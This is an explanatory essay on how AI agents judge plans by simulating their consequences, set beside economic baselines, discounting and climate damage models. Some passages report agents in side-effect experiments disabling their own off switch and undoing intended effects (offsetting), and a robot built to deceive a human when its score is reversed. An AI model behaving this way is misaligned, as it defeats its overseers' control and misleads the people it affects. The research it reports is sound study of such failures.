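# Can an AI agent be trusted to evaluate its own planned actions by simulating their consequences?

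## How an agent judges a plan by simulating it

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. Agents that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, browse websites, edit software and operate business tools. Many choose each action directly from what they observe. Others first predict an action's consequences, score the prediction, and use the score to decide what to do. These agents evaluate their own plans, and the people who depend on them need to know how reliable that evaluation is.

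The forecasts come from a world model, which is whatever an agent uses to predict how the world will change after an action. It may be a physics simulator, a trained neural network, or a language model that describes in words what would happen next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that animals carry a small model of their surroundings in their heads and try out actions on it. Forecasts matter most for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

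Researchers disagree about whether language models contain world models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that systems that generate text piece by piece cannot have them. For judging plans, it is enough to define a world model by what it does. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines a text world model as anything that takes a situation and a possible action and returns a written description of the situation that would follow. Tests can then show whether the description is right.

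Most plans take more than one step, so the model has to forecast several steps ahead. In this kind of forecast, called a rollout, the model bases each prediction on the previous one. To predict the result of a third click on a website, for example, it starts from the page it predicted after the second click, which may differ from the page that would really appear.

### The calculation

A forecast alone does not tell an agent whether a plan is good. The agent also needs a view of how much each outcome is worth, and something to compare the plan with. That something is the baseline, the forecast of what would happen without the plan. The value of a plan is the sum, over all the outcomes it might have, of each outcome's probability times its worth, minus the same sum for the baseline:

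V(plan) = Σ P(o | plan) × W(o) − Σ P(o | baseline) × W(o)

Here o stands for an outcome, P for its probability, W for its worth, and Σ for adding up over all outcomes.

Suppose an agent runs a city's bus network and is considering cutting some routes. It evaluates the plan in five steps.

1. *Set the baseline.* If nothing changes, the agent forecasts, the network will cost $40 million a year and carry 10 million trips.
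2. *Predict the effects.* Cutting the routes would save $4.0 million a year. The agent gives equal chances to a loss of 200,000 trips and a loss of 400,000, so it expects to lose 300,000.
3. *Value the effects.* The agent counts each trip as worth $5.
4. *Compare the plans.* The uncut network is worth $50 million in trips minus $40 million in costs, or $10.0 million. The smaller network is worth $48.5 million minus $36 million, or $12.5 million. The net gain from cutting is $2.5 million a year.
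5. *Act.* If no other plan scores higher, the agent cuts the routes.

Subtracting $1.5 million (300,000 lost trips at $5 each) from the $4.0 million saved gives the same answer in fewer steps. However, this shorter calculation leaves out the baseline from which the changes are measured.

If the agent only ranks plans against each other, the baseline doesn't affect the order, because the agent subtracts the same amount from each plan. But the baseline can determine whether the agent should do anything at all. The numbers also differ in whether they can be checked against what happens. Counting next year's passengers will show how far off the 300,000 was, but not whether a trip is worth $5.

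### Agents that simulate before they act

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, described a simple version of the idea in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014). Christian Blum, a doctoral student, had programmed a small wheeled robot with what Winfield called a consequence engine. Every half second, the engine simulates about 30 possible next actions, following each for roughly 70 centimetres of movement. It evaluates how each would affect the robot and others nearby, and blocks those with bad consequences. Depending on the robot's purpose, a bad consequence may be an unsafe outcome or a breach of an industrial standard. The robot's ordinary controller runs alongside the engine and chooses among the remaining actions.

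In practice, blocking actions and choosing between them were less distinct than this suggests. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the robot in the ethics experiments scored every action and took the one with the highest score. The score was a weighted sum of how close the action brought the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a "human", and how close it brought the robot to the humans. The humans were other robots, heading for a virtual hole in the floor that they could not detect.

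With one such stand-in, the robot changed course and intercepted it every time. When Winfield's team added a second, the robot saved both in 3 of 33 runs, one in 16, and neither in 14, although it had time to save one. Winfield, in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), attributes the failures to dithering, in which the robot set off towards one stand-in, detected the other, turned, and reached neither in time. The score did not penalize changing course. An agent that re-evaluates its next move twice a second can therefore make a series of reasonable choices that together form a poor plan.

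In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) later rebuilt the engine as a separate "Ethical Layer" on top of a robot's controller. One module generates alternative actions, a second predicts their outcomes, a third evaluates the outcomes against rules, and a fourth explains the choice to people. If no alternative passes, the evaluation module can have the first module generate more. They argue that a separate layer lets others scrutinise it on its own and supplies the data for a report when something goes wrong, though engineers could in principle have spread these functions through the controller.

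Language-model agents go through much the same steps in words. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SimuRA*, built an agent that browses the web. It first summarises the current page. A policy, the part that proposes actions, then generates 20 suggestions, which the agent groups into distinct options. The world model predicts a summary of what would follow each option, and a critic grades how far the predicted situation advances the user's goal. The agent takes the option with the best grade and turns it into a concrete click or keystroke. For a plan of n actions, the score is

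Σ v(sₙ) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₂) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

where s₀ is the present situation, a₁ to aₙ are the actions, s₁ to sₙ are the predicted situations, v is the critic's grade, and the sum runs over all the ways events might unfold. This is the first half of the value formula, with the probability of an outcome split into one factor for each step of the rollout. In their experiments Deng and colleagues looked only one step ahead, so the long product shrank to a single factor.

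SimuRA correctly answered 32.2% of 90 flight searches, each with three to eight conditions such as the airports or the type of ticket. An existing web agent answered none correctly, and a version of SimuRA that took the policy's first suggestion without simulating anything answered 14.4%. The comparison with that version is more informative because only the planning differs. Simulation more than doubled the success rate on flight searches, but raised it only from 19% to 23% on a broader set of web tasks. The runs date from late 2024 and used GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence of what agents can do today. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) still uses a similar design, in which a language model lists candidate actions, a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each, and the agent executes the candidate whose prediction scores highest. The model that proposes the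 actions also scores the predictions. SimuRA similarly uses language models with different prompts to propose actions, predict their outcomes and evaluate them.

Lookahead is only one use of a world model. Li and colleagues sort the uses into training, live operation and evaluation. In training, a world model can produce practice material for an agent, stand in for a website or software tool, or simulate a human user. In live operation, it can search many possible futures or screen an action the agent has already proposed, which is how a predictive guardrail works. In evaluation, it supplies simulated users and environments for testing agents. Some world models replace resource-intensive experiments. The one in *MLE-World* (2026) predicts a machine-learning program's output from its code, so the agent doesn't have to run it.

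### The same calculation in economics

Economists applied this calculation to climate policy long before language models existed. An integrated assessment model joins the economy and the climate to estimate the costs and benefits of climate policy. One of them, DICE, goes back to about 1990, and Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set out its 2023 version. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a damage function turns the rise in temperature into a loss of economic output: about 3.1% of output at 3 °C of warming. Cutting emissions costs output as well. The model searches for the path of cuts that makes total welfare as large as possible:

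W = Σ U[c(t), L(t)] × Ψ(t)

U is the well-being that a population of size L gets from consuming c per person in period t, and Ψ discounts that well-being by 1% for each year into the future. The baseline assumes that 2023 policies continue indefinitely. The model also estimates the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that projections spanning at least a century often rest on "very thin evidence", and the economist Robert Pindyck has argued that such models give a false impression of precision.

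Macroeconomic policy models do the same for decisions about interest rates, taxes and public spending. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, use one called FRB/US. Its equations, as Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *The FRB/US Model*, describe them, cover how households spend, how firms hire and invest, how prices and wages move, and what people expect. The staff can run it many times with random shocks to get a range of outcomes. In one set of 1,000 runs, 70% put unemployment between 3.8% and 7.0% after three years, around a baseline of 5.4%. To compare policies, the staff add a formula for what they want to avoid, which Brayton and colleagues, in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model* (2014), write as

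L = Σ 0.99ᵗ × [ωπ(π − 2)² + ωu(u − u*)² + ωi(Δi)²]

L is the total loss, and t counts quarters of a year. The three terms penalise inflation π that differs from 2%, unemployment u that differs from its normal long-run level u*, and abrupt changes in the interest rate i. The weights ω set how much each term counts, and the factor 0.99 makes later losses count less. Value is the negative of loss, so the plan with the highest value is the interest-rate path with the smallest loss.

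Brayton and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the baseline, the weights and the model. With policymakers' projections of September 2012 as the baseline and equal weights on the three terms, the calculated policy kept interest rates near zero for three quarters longer than the baseline. A tenfold weight on unemployment added another three quarters. Using a revised version of the model also changed the path, as did using a more optimistic baseline.

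| Ingredient | Bus agent | SimuRA | DICE | Federal Reserve staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The uncut network | None; candidate actions compete with each other | Climate policies of 2023, extended | Policymakers' projections |
| Prediction | Savings and lost trips | Summary of the next situation on the web | Output, emissions, temperature | Inflation and unemployment |
| Worth | Dollars saved, and $5 a trip | A language model's grade of progress | Discounted well-being from consumption | Squared misses, counted as loss |
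| Choice | Cut or keep the routes | Action with the best grade | Emission cuts with the highest welfare | Interest-rate path with the lowest loss |

The two cases are similar in structure because both involve predicting what an option would do, deciding how much the results matter, and using the comparison to inform a choice. The economic record is useful because economists have publicly debated each of these steps for decades.

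### Where the comparison is weak

Agents mostly make many small, repeatable decisions and get quick feedback, while governments make a few large ones. The consequence engine re-evaluated its options twice a second, whereas the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee meets eight times a year, according to the New York Fed's *The Federal Reserve in the 21st Century*. DICE advances in five-year steps. When a web agent predicts the wrong page, it sees the actual page moments later, and its developers can collect thousands of such errors and correct for them. A government that sets a carbon tax cannot rerun the twenty-first century with a different tax to compare the results.

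The economic record is therefore a poor guide to an agent's routine clicks and a much better one to its rare, slow or irreversible decisions. Cutting bus routes is one of these decisions, because there is only one network, passengers take months to react, and the agent never observes what would have happened that year if it had left the routes alone.

In another respect, an agent's simulation is harder to trust than the Federal Reserve's. The Fed publishes the equations of its FRB/US model, and a committee considers the results before making a decision. Brayton and colleagues stress that judgement still plays an important part in what the central bank does. An agent like SimuRA acts directly on the highest-scoring plan, and its world model is a language model, with no list of equations for an outsider to read.

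### Three senses of trust

Someone might doubt the bus agent's $2.5 million figure for three reasons. The forecast of 300,000 lost trips may be wrong, the $5 figure may come from someone who benefits when routes close, or the agent may have intended to cut the routes regardless of the forecast. Researchers have produced each of these failures in experiments.

The most familiar worry is that the simulation may be inaccurate. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent played Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. The agent planned its orders using a language model that simulated the game, and the researchers then replayed those orders in the real game engine. When the language model did not have the other players' moves, the plans looked more successful in the simulation than they were in the game. Simulation can be more accurate in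 other settings. Li and colleagues report that world models with specialised training predict a single step correctly about 99% of the time in simple text-based worlds. They also describe a stricter test, which measures how many of the plans that succeed in the world model also succeed in reality. That share stays high in tightly structured environments and drops in open-ended ones.

An agent can forecast accurately and still choose actions that serve the wrong party. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had a robot, standing in for a human, play a guessing game by walking to one of two buttons. A second robot knew the right button. About once a second, it predicted the results of five possible actions, including doing nothing and pointing to a button, and scored each result for the human and for itself. When it ranked actions by the human's score, it waved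 the human away from the wrong button. When it ranked them by its own score, it ignored the human and went to the right button itself. When it ranked them by the negative of the human's score, it pointed the human to the wrong button. The three versions used the same predictor and differed in one line of code, so a reviewer who checked only the predictions would have passed all of them. The baseline or the forecast can also introduce this kind of bias, even if nobody intends it.

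Finally, the agent has to act on the forecast. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks such as sliding boxes onto targets, finding a way through rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. Agents could try out moves in an exact copy of the environment, so inaccurate forecasts were not a problem. The paper also tested agents on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Across both kinds of task, some of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused about 15% of the rollouts, and some overrode a simulated result with their own confident reasoning. Performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when simulation was available or compulsory. On the tasks that required action, most models did worse on average with the simulator than without it. The exception was the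 GPT-5 family, the newest OpenAI models tested, so the problem may shrink as models improve. However, the larger GPT models also used the simulator less often than the smaller ones. For now, a reviewer who finds a favourable forecast next to an action cannot infer that the agent acted because of it.

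## Choosing the baseline and valuing the outcomes

The bus agent chose its baseline and the $5 value of a trip by judgement. Changing either can reverse the verdict, even if the forecast of what passengers will do stays the same. Suppose the city had already decided to run smaller buses on the same routes, which would have saved $3.0 million of the $4.0 million anyway. Cutting the routes then saves only another $1.0 million and still costs $1.5 million in lost trips, so a gain of $2.5 million becomes a loss of $0.5 million. If the agent instead keeps the original baseline but values a trip at $15, the 300,000 lost trips cost $4.5 million, and the plan again loses $0.5 million.

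Better data will not settle either number, but a reviewer can calculate that the verdict changes at $2.5 million of savings that would have come anyway, or at $13.33 a trip. The only remaining disagreement is then whether the right figure is above or below that threshold.

### The 2025 US tax law

In 2017 the US Congress passed tax cuts and set many of them to expire at the end of 2025. As that date approached, Republicans in Congress wanted to make them permanent, and the apparent cost depended on what forecasters assumed would happen otherwise. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* explains that forecasters using a current-law baseline assume temporary provisions end on schedule, while those using a current-policy baseline assume Congress extends them.

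The Congressional Budget Office (2025), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, found that the enacted law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034 relative to current law, with revenue falling by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion. The office also found that the same law would reduce deficits by $366 billion relative to current policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). The office's director, Swagel (2025), gave senators similar estimates for the tax section of an earlier draft in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*. That section would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits relative to current law and reduce them by $0.3 trillion relative to current policy.

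The office projected the same deficit with the law in force in both calculations. The results differ because the current-policy baseline is about $3.8 trillion higher, since it already includes the cost of keeping the old tax cuts. For the June draft, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) built that baseline by adding the extension of 26 provisions of the 2017 act.

The choice of baseline determined whether the bill could pass, because Republicans used reconciliation, a Senate procedure that needs only a simple majority but bars a bill from widening deficits beyond the ten-year budget window. Permanent tax cuts break that rule when measured against current law, unless Congress pays for them, but comply when measured against current policy because they then count as costing nothing. Lindsey Graham, a Republican who supported the bill and chaired the Senate Budget Committee, announced that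 the Congressional Budget Act gave the chair the authority to set the baseline, and he chose current policy, as Thomson Reuters' *Senate Makes a Move Toward Tax Reform* reports.

Supporters had a serious argument. Extending the cuts would leave taxpayers' rates the same, so it was "not a change in current tax policy", according to the Office of Senator Mike Crapo's *Crapo Statement on JCT Analysis of Tax Title*. Crapo, who chaired the committee that wrote the tax section, also complained that forecasters unfairly assume that many spending programmes will continue but that temporary tax cuts will end.

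Opponents replied that somebody has to count each cost once. Leddy, in *Tax Reform Scoring Tactic Risky, Say Experts*, reports that Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress answered Crapo that spending programmes look free to continue because Congress counted their cost when it adopted them. The 2017 tax cuts looked cheaper at the time because they were temporary. If Congress then treats the extension as free, the cost of the later years never appears in any estimate. George Callas of Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, pointed out that a future Congress could use the same method to introduce public health insurance for everyone for one year, then make it permanent at an official cost of zero. Senate Democrats (2025) added that Congress had measured bills against current law for four decades.

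Current policy shows how tax bills will differ from last year's, and current law shows how the country's finances will differ if Congress passes the bill instead of doing nothing. Someone deciding how to vote needs the second comparison even if, as may well be true, Congress would probably have passed some other extension instead. If a legislature's own probable decisions go into the baseline, a bill appears to cost less the more determined the legislature is to pass it, although the Treasury has to borrow the money in any case. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) later calculated that the law had raised projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $4.7 trillion, including interest and the law's effects on the economy.

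An agent that acts repeatedly could do the same thing without anyone intending it. The bus agent might suspend the routes for a month as a trial, then evaluate a permanent cut against the network with those routes already suspended, so that the cut appears to lose no passengers.

### Baselines for an AI's side effects

AI researchers met the baseline problem when they tried to stop agents from causing needless damage. An agent carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, and a designer cannot list every vase in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general penalty instead. At every step the agent receives

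task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets how heavily that counts. An agent told to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The small gain from walking through the vase does not.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. This works when only the agent changes things, but it can fail otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a small simulated restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, and the agent is penalized. With two of the three measures of d that the researchers tested, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. They call this interference, which means preventing changes that the agent isn't responsible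 for.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start, so the person eats the sushi in the baseline too. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, undoing the effect its designers wanted. This behaviour is called offsetting.

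Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares the present with what would have happened if it had skipped only its latest action. It is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But comparing only the two present states misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline by then includes the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by simulating both situations forward with the agent doing nothing and comparing the two futures.

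How the agent measures the distance matters as well. One measure asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, this measure failed with all three baselines: the agent shoved the box into a corner, from which it could never retrieve it. The researchers' own measure, relative reachability, counts how many options the agent has closed off:

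d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, b the baseline state, N the number of possible states, and R(b; x) how easily the agent could reach state x from b. With this measure and stepwise inaction, the agent avoided interference, offsetting and pushing the box into the corner. It also avoided all three with attainable utility, a related measure of how much the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals has changed.

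In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in their options left it alone. However, the second kind of penalty also discourages changes that people want.

These experiments used small grids and gave the agent a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. A real agent would have to predict that too, so its errors would affect the baseline as well as the plan's predicted outcome. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues note that if an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better default, but found it hard to define such a default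 for tasks in general. The Senate's dispute was similar, since the tax cuts would have expired if Congress had done nothing, and the bill's supporters wanted "carry on as before" to be the default.

Later work changed the baseline but still needed one. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers rewarded the agent for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later. This reward alone gave the agent a reason to interfere again. For example, an agent that might later have to serve the sushi has a reason to stop the diner from eating it. They therefore counted only future tasks that would also have been possible under a default policy, and proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments without randomness. They also identified a case where offsetting is desirable. If an agent opens a door on its way out and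 the wind would then knock over a vase, the agent should close the door, but stepwise inaction gives it no reason to. The same year, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied a version of attainable utility to SafeLife, a far larger simulated world, and avoided many side effects with a modest loss in performance. Their penalty still compared each action with doing nothing. Someone still has to choose an agent's default, and that choice depends on the task.

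### What a future harm is worth today

Once an agent or an economist has a baseline, the differences from it need values, and some differences lie far in the future. Economists usually convert future amounts into present ones with a discount rate. The standard formula for it goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying model in 1928:

r = δ + η × g

The discount rate r has two parts. The first, δ, discounts future well-being merely because it comes later. The second, ηg, reflects the expectation that people will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them than it does to people now. Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η sets how quickly a dollar's importance falls as people get richer. With η = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income; with η = 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

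Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, that gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who developed DICE, used 1.5% and 2 in the 2007 version of that model. With growth of 1.4%, those choices give 4.3%. To find what a harm H in t years is worth today, divide it by the accumulated discount:

present value = H / (1 + r)ᵗ

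The present value of $1 million of harm in 100 years is about $249,000 at Stern's discount rate and about $15,000 at Nordhaus's. Two economists who agreed about the harm but used these different rates would therefore differ by a factor of almost 17 on how much to spend preventing it. Neither η nor δ alone explains the whole gap. Raising Stern's η to 2 lowers the present value to about $70,000, and raising his δ to 1.5% instead lowers it to about $63,000.

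Stern chose a low δ on ethical grounds. He argued that a person's suffering does not matter less because that person is born later, so the only acceptable reason to discount well-being is the small chance that humanity will have died out. Nordhaus based his rate on the returns investors expect from ordinary projects, which are well above 1.4%. At 4.3%, $15,000 grows to $1 million in a century, so a society that spends $249,000 to prevent the harm could have left its descendants much better off by investing the money. This argument works only if someone invests the money and leaves it alone for a hundred years for people who cannot yet enforce the promise, and Stern's defenders doubt that anyone will.

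Nordhaus also tested Stern's assumptions on an extreme case, a flaw in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onward, forever. Under those assumptions, people today should give up as much as 56% of one year's consumption to remove it. Many readers find that absurd, although someone who shares Stern's ethics can accept the result and question the intuition. Market returns have the advantage of being observable, but more observation won't settle whether they should determine what one generation owes another. Nordhaus has since moved partway toward Stern, and the 2023 version of DICE discounts future well-being by 1% a year.

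Agents that learn by trial and error also discount later outcomes, usually by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.99, a harm 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its full weight. Designers often pick this factor because it makes training stable, and may not notice that it also sets how much weight the agent gives to late consequences.

### The official price of carbon in the United States

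The discount rate has directly affected US regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), federal agencies have used the social cost of carbon since 2008. That year a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy rules because the government had put no value on lower emissions. The judges held that the value was uncertain but certainly not zero. The Obama administration then set up a working group to produce one figure for all agencies, and each administration since has changed it.

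| Year | Central estimate, per tonne | Discount rate | Whose harm counts | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | The world's | First common figure, an average across three integrated assessment models |
| 2013 | About $33 | 3% | The world's | Newer versions of the same three models |
| 2017 | About $1 to $7 | 7% and 3% | The United States' | Trump administration disbanded the working group and dropped harm abroad |
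| 2021 | $51 | 3% | The world's | Biden administration restored the Obama-era method, with an adjustment for inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | The world's | Environmental Protection Agency adopted new climate and damage models and a lower rate |
| 2025 | None | None | The United States', if a statute requires an estimate | Second Trump administration told agencies to stop |

The first two rows are for a tonne emitted in 2010 and the next three for one emitted in 2020, in dollars of different years, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences come mostly from judgement. With the discount rate unchanged at 3%, leaving out harm abroad cut the estimate to about a seventh. New science explains part of the rise to $190, but the discount rate also had a large effect. With the same new models, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

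The current policy dates from January 2025, when an executive order disbanded the working group for a second time. In May the White House's acting regulatory chief sent agencies *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), which repeated the order's claim that the calculation suffers from "logical deficiencies" and "politicization". Clark revoked the $190 figure and told agencies not to put a money value on climate damage unless their governing statutes plainly require it (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Where a statute does, agencies should do the minimum and count only domestic effects. Argus Media quotes Clark's expectation that such cases "will be few to none" and his reason, that the uncertainties "are too great".

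When an agency leaves a harm out of its total because the harm's value is very uncertain, it gets the same result as if it had valued the harm at zero. Not knowing whether a tonne of emissions does $50 or $200 of damage is no reason to think it does none.

In late 2026, the United States has no official social cost of carbon. The ban rests on an executive order and a memo, which a later president can withdraw, and Congress has not legislated on the matter. A larger legal fight is over whether the EPA can regulate greenhouse gases at all. In February 2026 the agency rescinded its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the decision in court, and the case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). A win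 for the challengers would not by itself restore an official social cost of carbon.

The vehicle rules show how much such choices can affect a verdict. In 2024 the EPA estimated that new emission standards would bring net economic benefits. In 2026 it estimated that rescinding them would also bring net benefits in three of the four scenarios it modelled. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* notes that the later analysis, unlike the earlier one, did not include the health effects of other pollutants from the same vehicles.

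### Whose outcomes count

Values also decide whose gains an agent pursues. The guessing-game robots of Vanderelst and Winfield isolate this step, because the helpful, competitive and aggressive versions differed only in how they scored the same predictions. Each version first gave both players a score based on d, the distance between the player's predicted final position and the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

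A player standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and the score approaches 1 as the player gets farther from it. The three versions of the robot differed in one line of code, which set which player's score counted. The aggressive version put a minus sign in front of that score. In all three versions, the robot intervened only when the scores of its best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

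To help, the robot had to predict that the human would believe it when it pointed at a button. Reversing the sign of its score let it use the same prediction to deceive. Bad values can also be hard to detect from behavior. When the human was already walking to the wrong button, the aggressive robot did nothing, just as the helpful robot did when the human was walking to the right one. Even the helpful robot's score only approximated the human's interests, since it rewarded distance from the wrong button rather than arrival at the right one.

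The experimenters edited the line themselves, so the result is not evidence that an agent would alter its own values. Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring robots to confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before operating. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that the problem needs law as well as engineering.

Choosing good values is harder than protecting them. In their paper on the Ethical Layer, Vanderelst and Winfield point out that how a robot reduces its simulated outcomes to one number determines which ethical rules it follows. They describe the choice of rules as an unsolved problem and use Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics for their demonstration. The programming language in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* also uses priorities that someone else has already decided.

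### Declared choices, and who should make them

Evaluators have to choose a baseline and a discount rate, so making these choices isn't cheating. Even an analyst who refuses to discount has chosen a rate of 0%. It is reasonable to expect evaluators to declare their choices and stick to them, and even critics of the 2025 tax scoring accepted this. Third Way's *4 Facts on the Budget Baseline Fight* (2025) calls the current-policy baseline a gimmick in reconciliation but says there is nothing wrong with it "as an intellectual exercise". Callas objected to "toggling back and forth" between baselines when it suits, not to either baseline. Declaring the choices also lets readers redo the calculation with their own values. For example, a reader who thinks a bus trip is worth $8 can work out that the plan still gains $1.6 million.

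Disclosing a choice informs readers, but it doesn't take the decision away from someone with a stake in the result. Both estimates of the tax law were public and loudly disputed, yet the Senate applied its rule to the chair's number.

A more basic obstacle with agents is that their values may not exist in a form that anyone could declare. A critic can look up the discount rate in DICE and change it. When a language model grades a predicted web page for "progress", it weighs the user's time and money and other people's interests in proportions that nobody wrote down, and those proportions may shift if the wording of the prompt changes. Before anyone could declare the values, the designer would have to replace the general grade with separate predictions and stated weights, as the Federal Reserve's staff do with inflation and unemployment.

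Who should choose those weights depends on who bears the consequences. A person who asks an agent to book a flight can decide what an hour of waiting is worth, because they will do the waiting. But the bus operator keeps the $4.0 million while passengers lose the trips, so its $5 figure deserves the same suspicion as Graham's baseline. Asking passengers what they would pay would be better, but it gives less weight to those with little money, who may depend on the bus most. For a public service, an elected council has a better claim to set the figure than the operator or the agent's developer.

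The agent that proposes the plan has the weakest claim to choose the baseline and the values, even if it has no interest in the result, because it can quickly calculate that the cut passes at $13 a trip and fails at $14. Anyone who has seen the scores can do the same, so whoever chooses the baseline and the values should fix them before the agent starts comparing plans.

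## Assumptions that the data do not settle

Even if an evaluator fixes the baseline and the values in advance, the forecast still needs a rule that links an action to its effects, and the data often cover only part of the range where the rule has to work. Suppose the city has only made cuts a third as large as the one the bus agent proposes, and each lost about 33,000 trips. The city's records would then fit three different rules equally well. If losses grow in proportion to the cut, the plan will lose 100,000 trips. If they grow with the square of the cut, because each missing route also makes connecting routes less useful, it will lose 300,000, which is the agent's forecast. If they grow with the cube, it will lose 900,000, and the expected gain of $2.5 million becomes a loss of $0.5 million.

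### The damage function in DICE

Climate economists face the same problem on a larger scale. The damage function in DICE gives the share of world output lost to warming as

D(T) = a × T²

where T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius and a is a fixed coefficient. Because of the square, twice the warming does four times the damage. In the 2016 version a was 0.00236, as the copy of the code hosted by GAMS, a maker of modelling software, shows. Barrage and Nordhaus raised it to 0.003467 for the 2023 version. The last two rows of the table below come from no version of DICE. They keep the 2023 loss at 3 °C and change only the exponent.

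| Damage function | Loss at 1.5 °C | Loss at 3 °C | Loss at 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE 2016 (square) | 0.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| DICE 2023 (square) | 0.8% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Straight line through the 2023 value at 3 °C | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Cube through the 2023 value at 3 °C | 0.4% | 3.1% | 25.0% |

At 1.5 °C, which is close to the warming so far, the curves differ by little more than one percentage point of output. Ordinary booms and recessions easily hide a difference of that size. At 6 °C the highest loss is four times the lowest.

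Small differences in the formula don't show at low temperatures. *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017), which introduced the 2016 version, defines the loss as D/(1 + D), while the code uses D itself. Both give 2.1% at 3 °C. At 6 °C the first gives 7.8% and the second gives 8.5%, which is the figure Nordhaus reports.

The evidence for the curve is reasonable at 3 °C and almost absent at 6 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus added three amounts to get the 3.12% loss at 3 °C. The first, 1.62%, came from a synthesis of published studies, which generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. The second, 1%, came from a separate study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. The third, 0.5%, was their own judgement of harms that researchers have not yet reliably measured.

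The published studies also overlap. In *Few and not so far between*, Howard and Sterner (2017) found that duplicate estimates and omitted variables make damage appear to rise more slowly with temperature than it does. The size of this bias depended heavily on how they treated speculative estimates for warming above 4 °C. Nordhaus reports that the survey behind the 2013 damage function, used in earlier versions of DICE, contained several numerical errors, so he and a colleague collected the studies again.

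Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to their 12.5% damage estimate for 6 °C. They fitted the quadratic curve to damage estimates for 1 to 4 °C, so the 12.5% comes from extending it beyond that range. They defend the limited range by noting that temperatures in their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. Under current policies, the model reaches 3.6 °C in 2100. That defence is fair for this century, but the 2016 code runs for 500 years, and the later centuries count for less only because of discounting.

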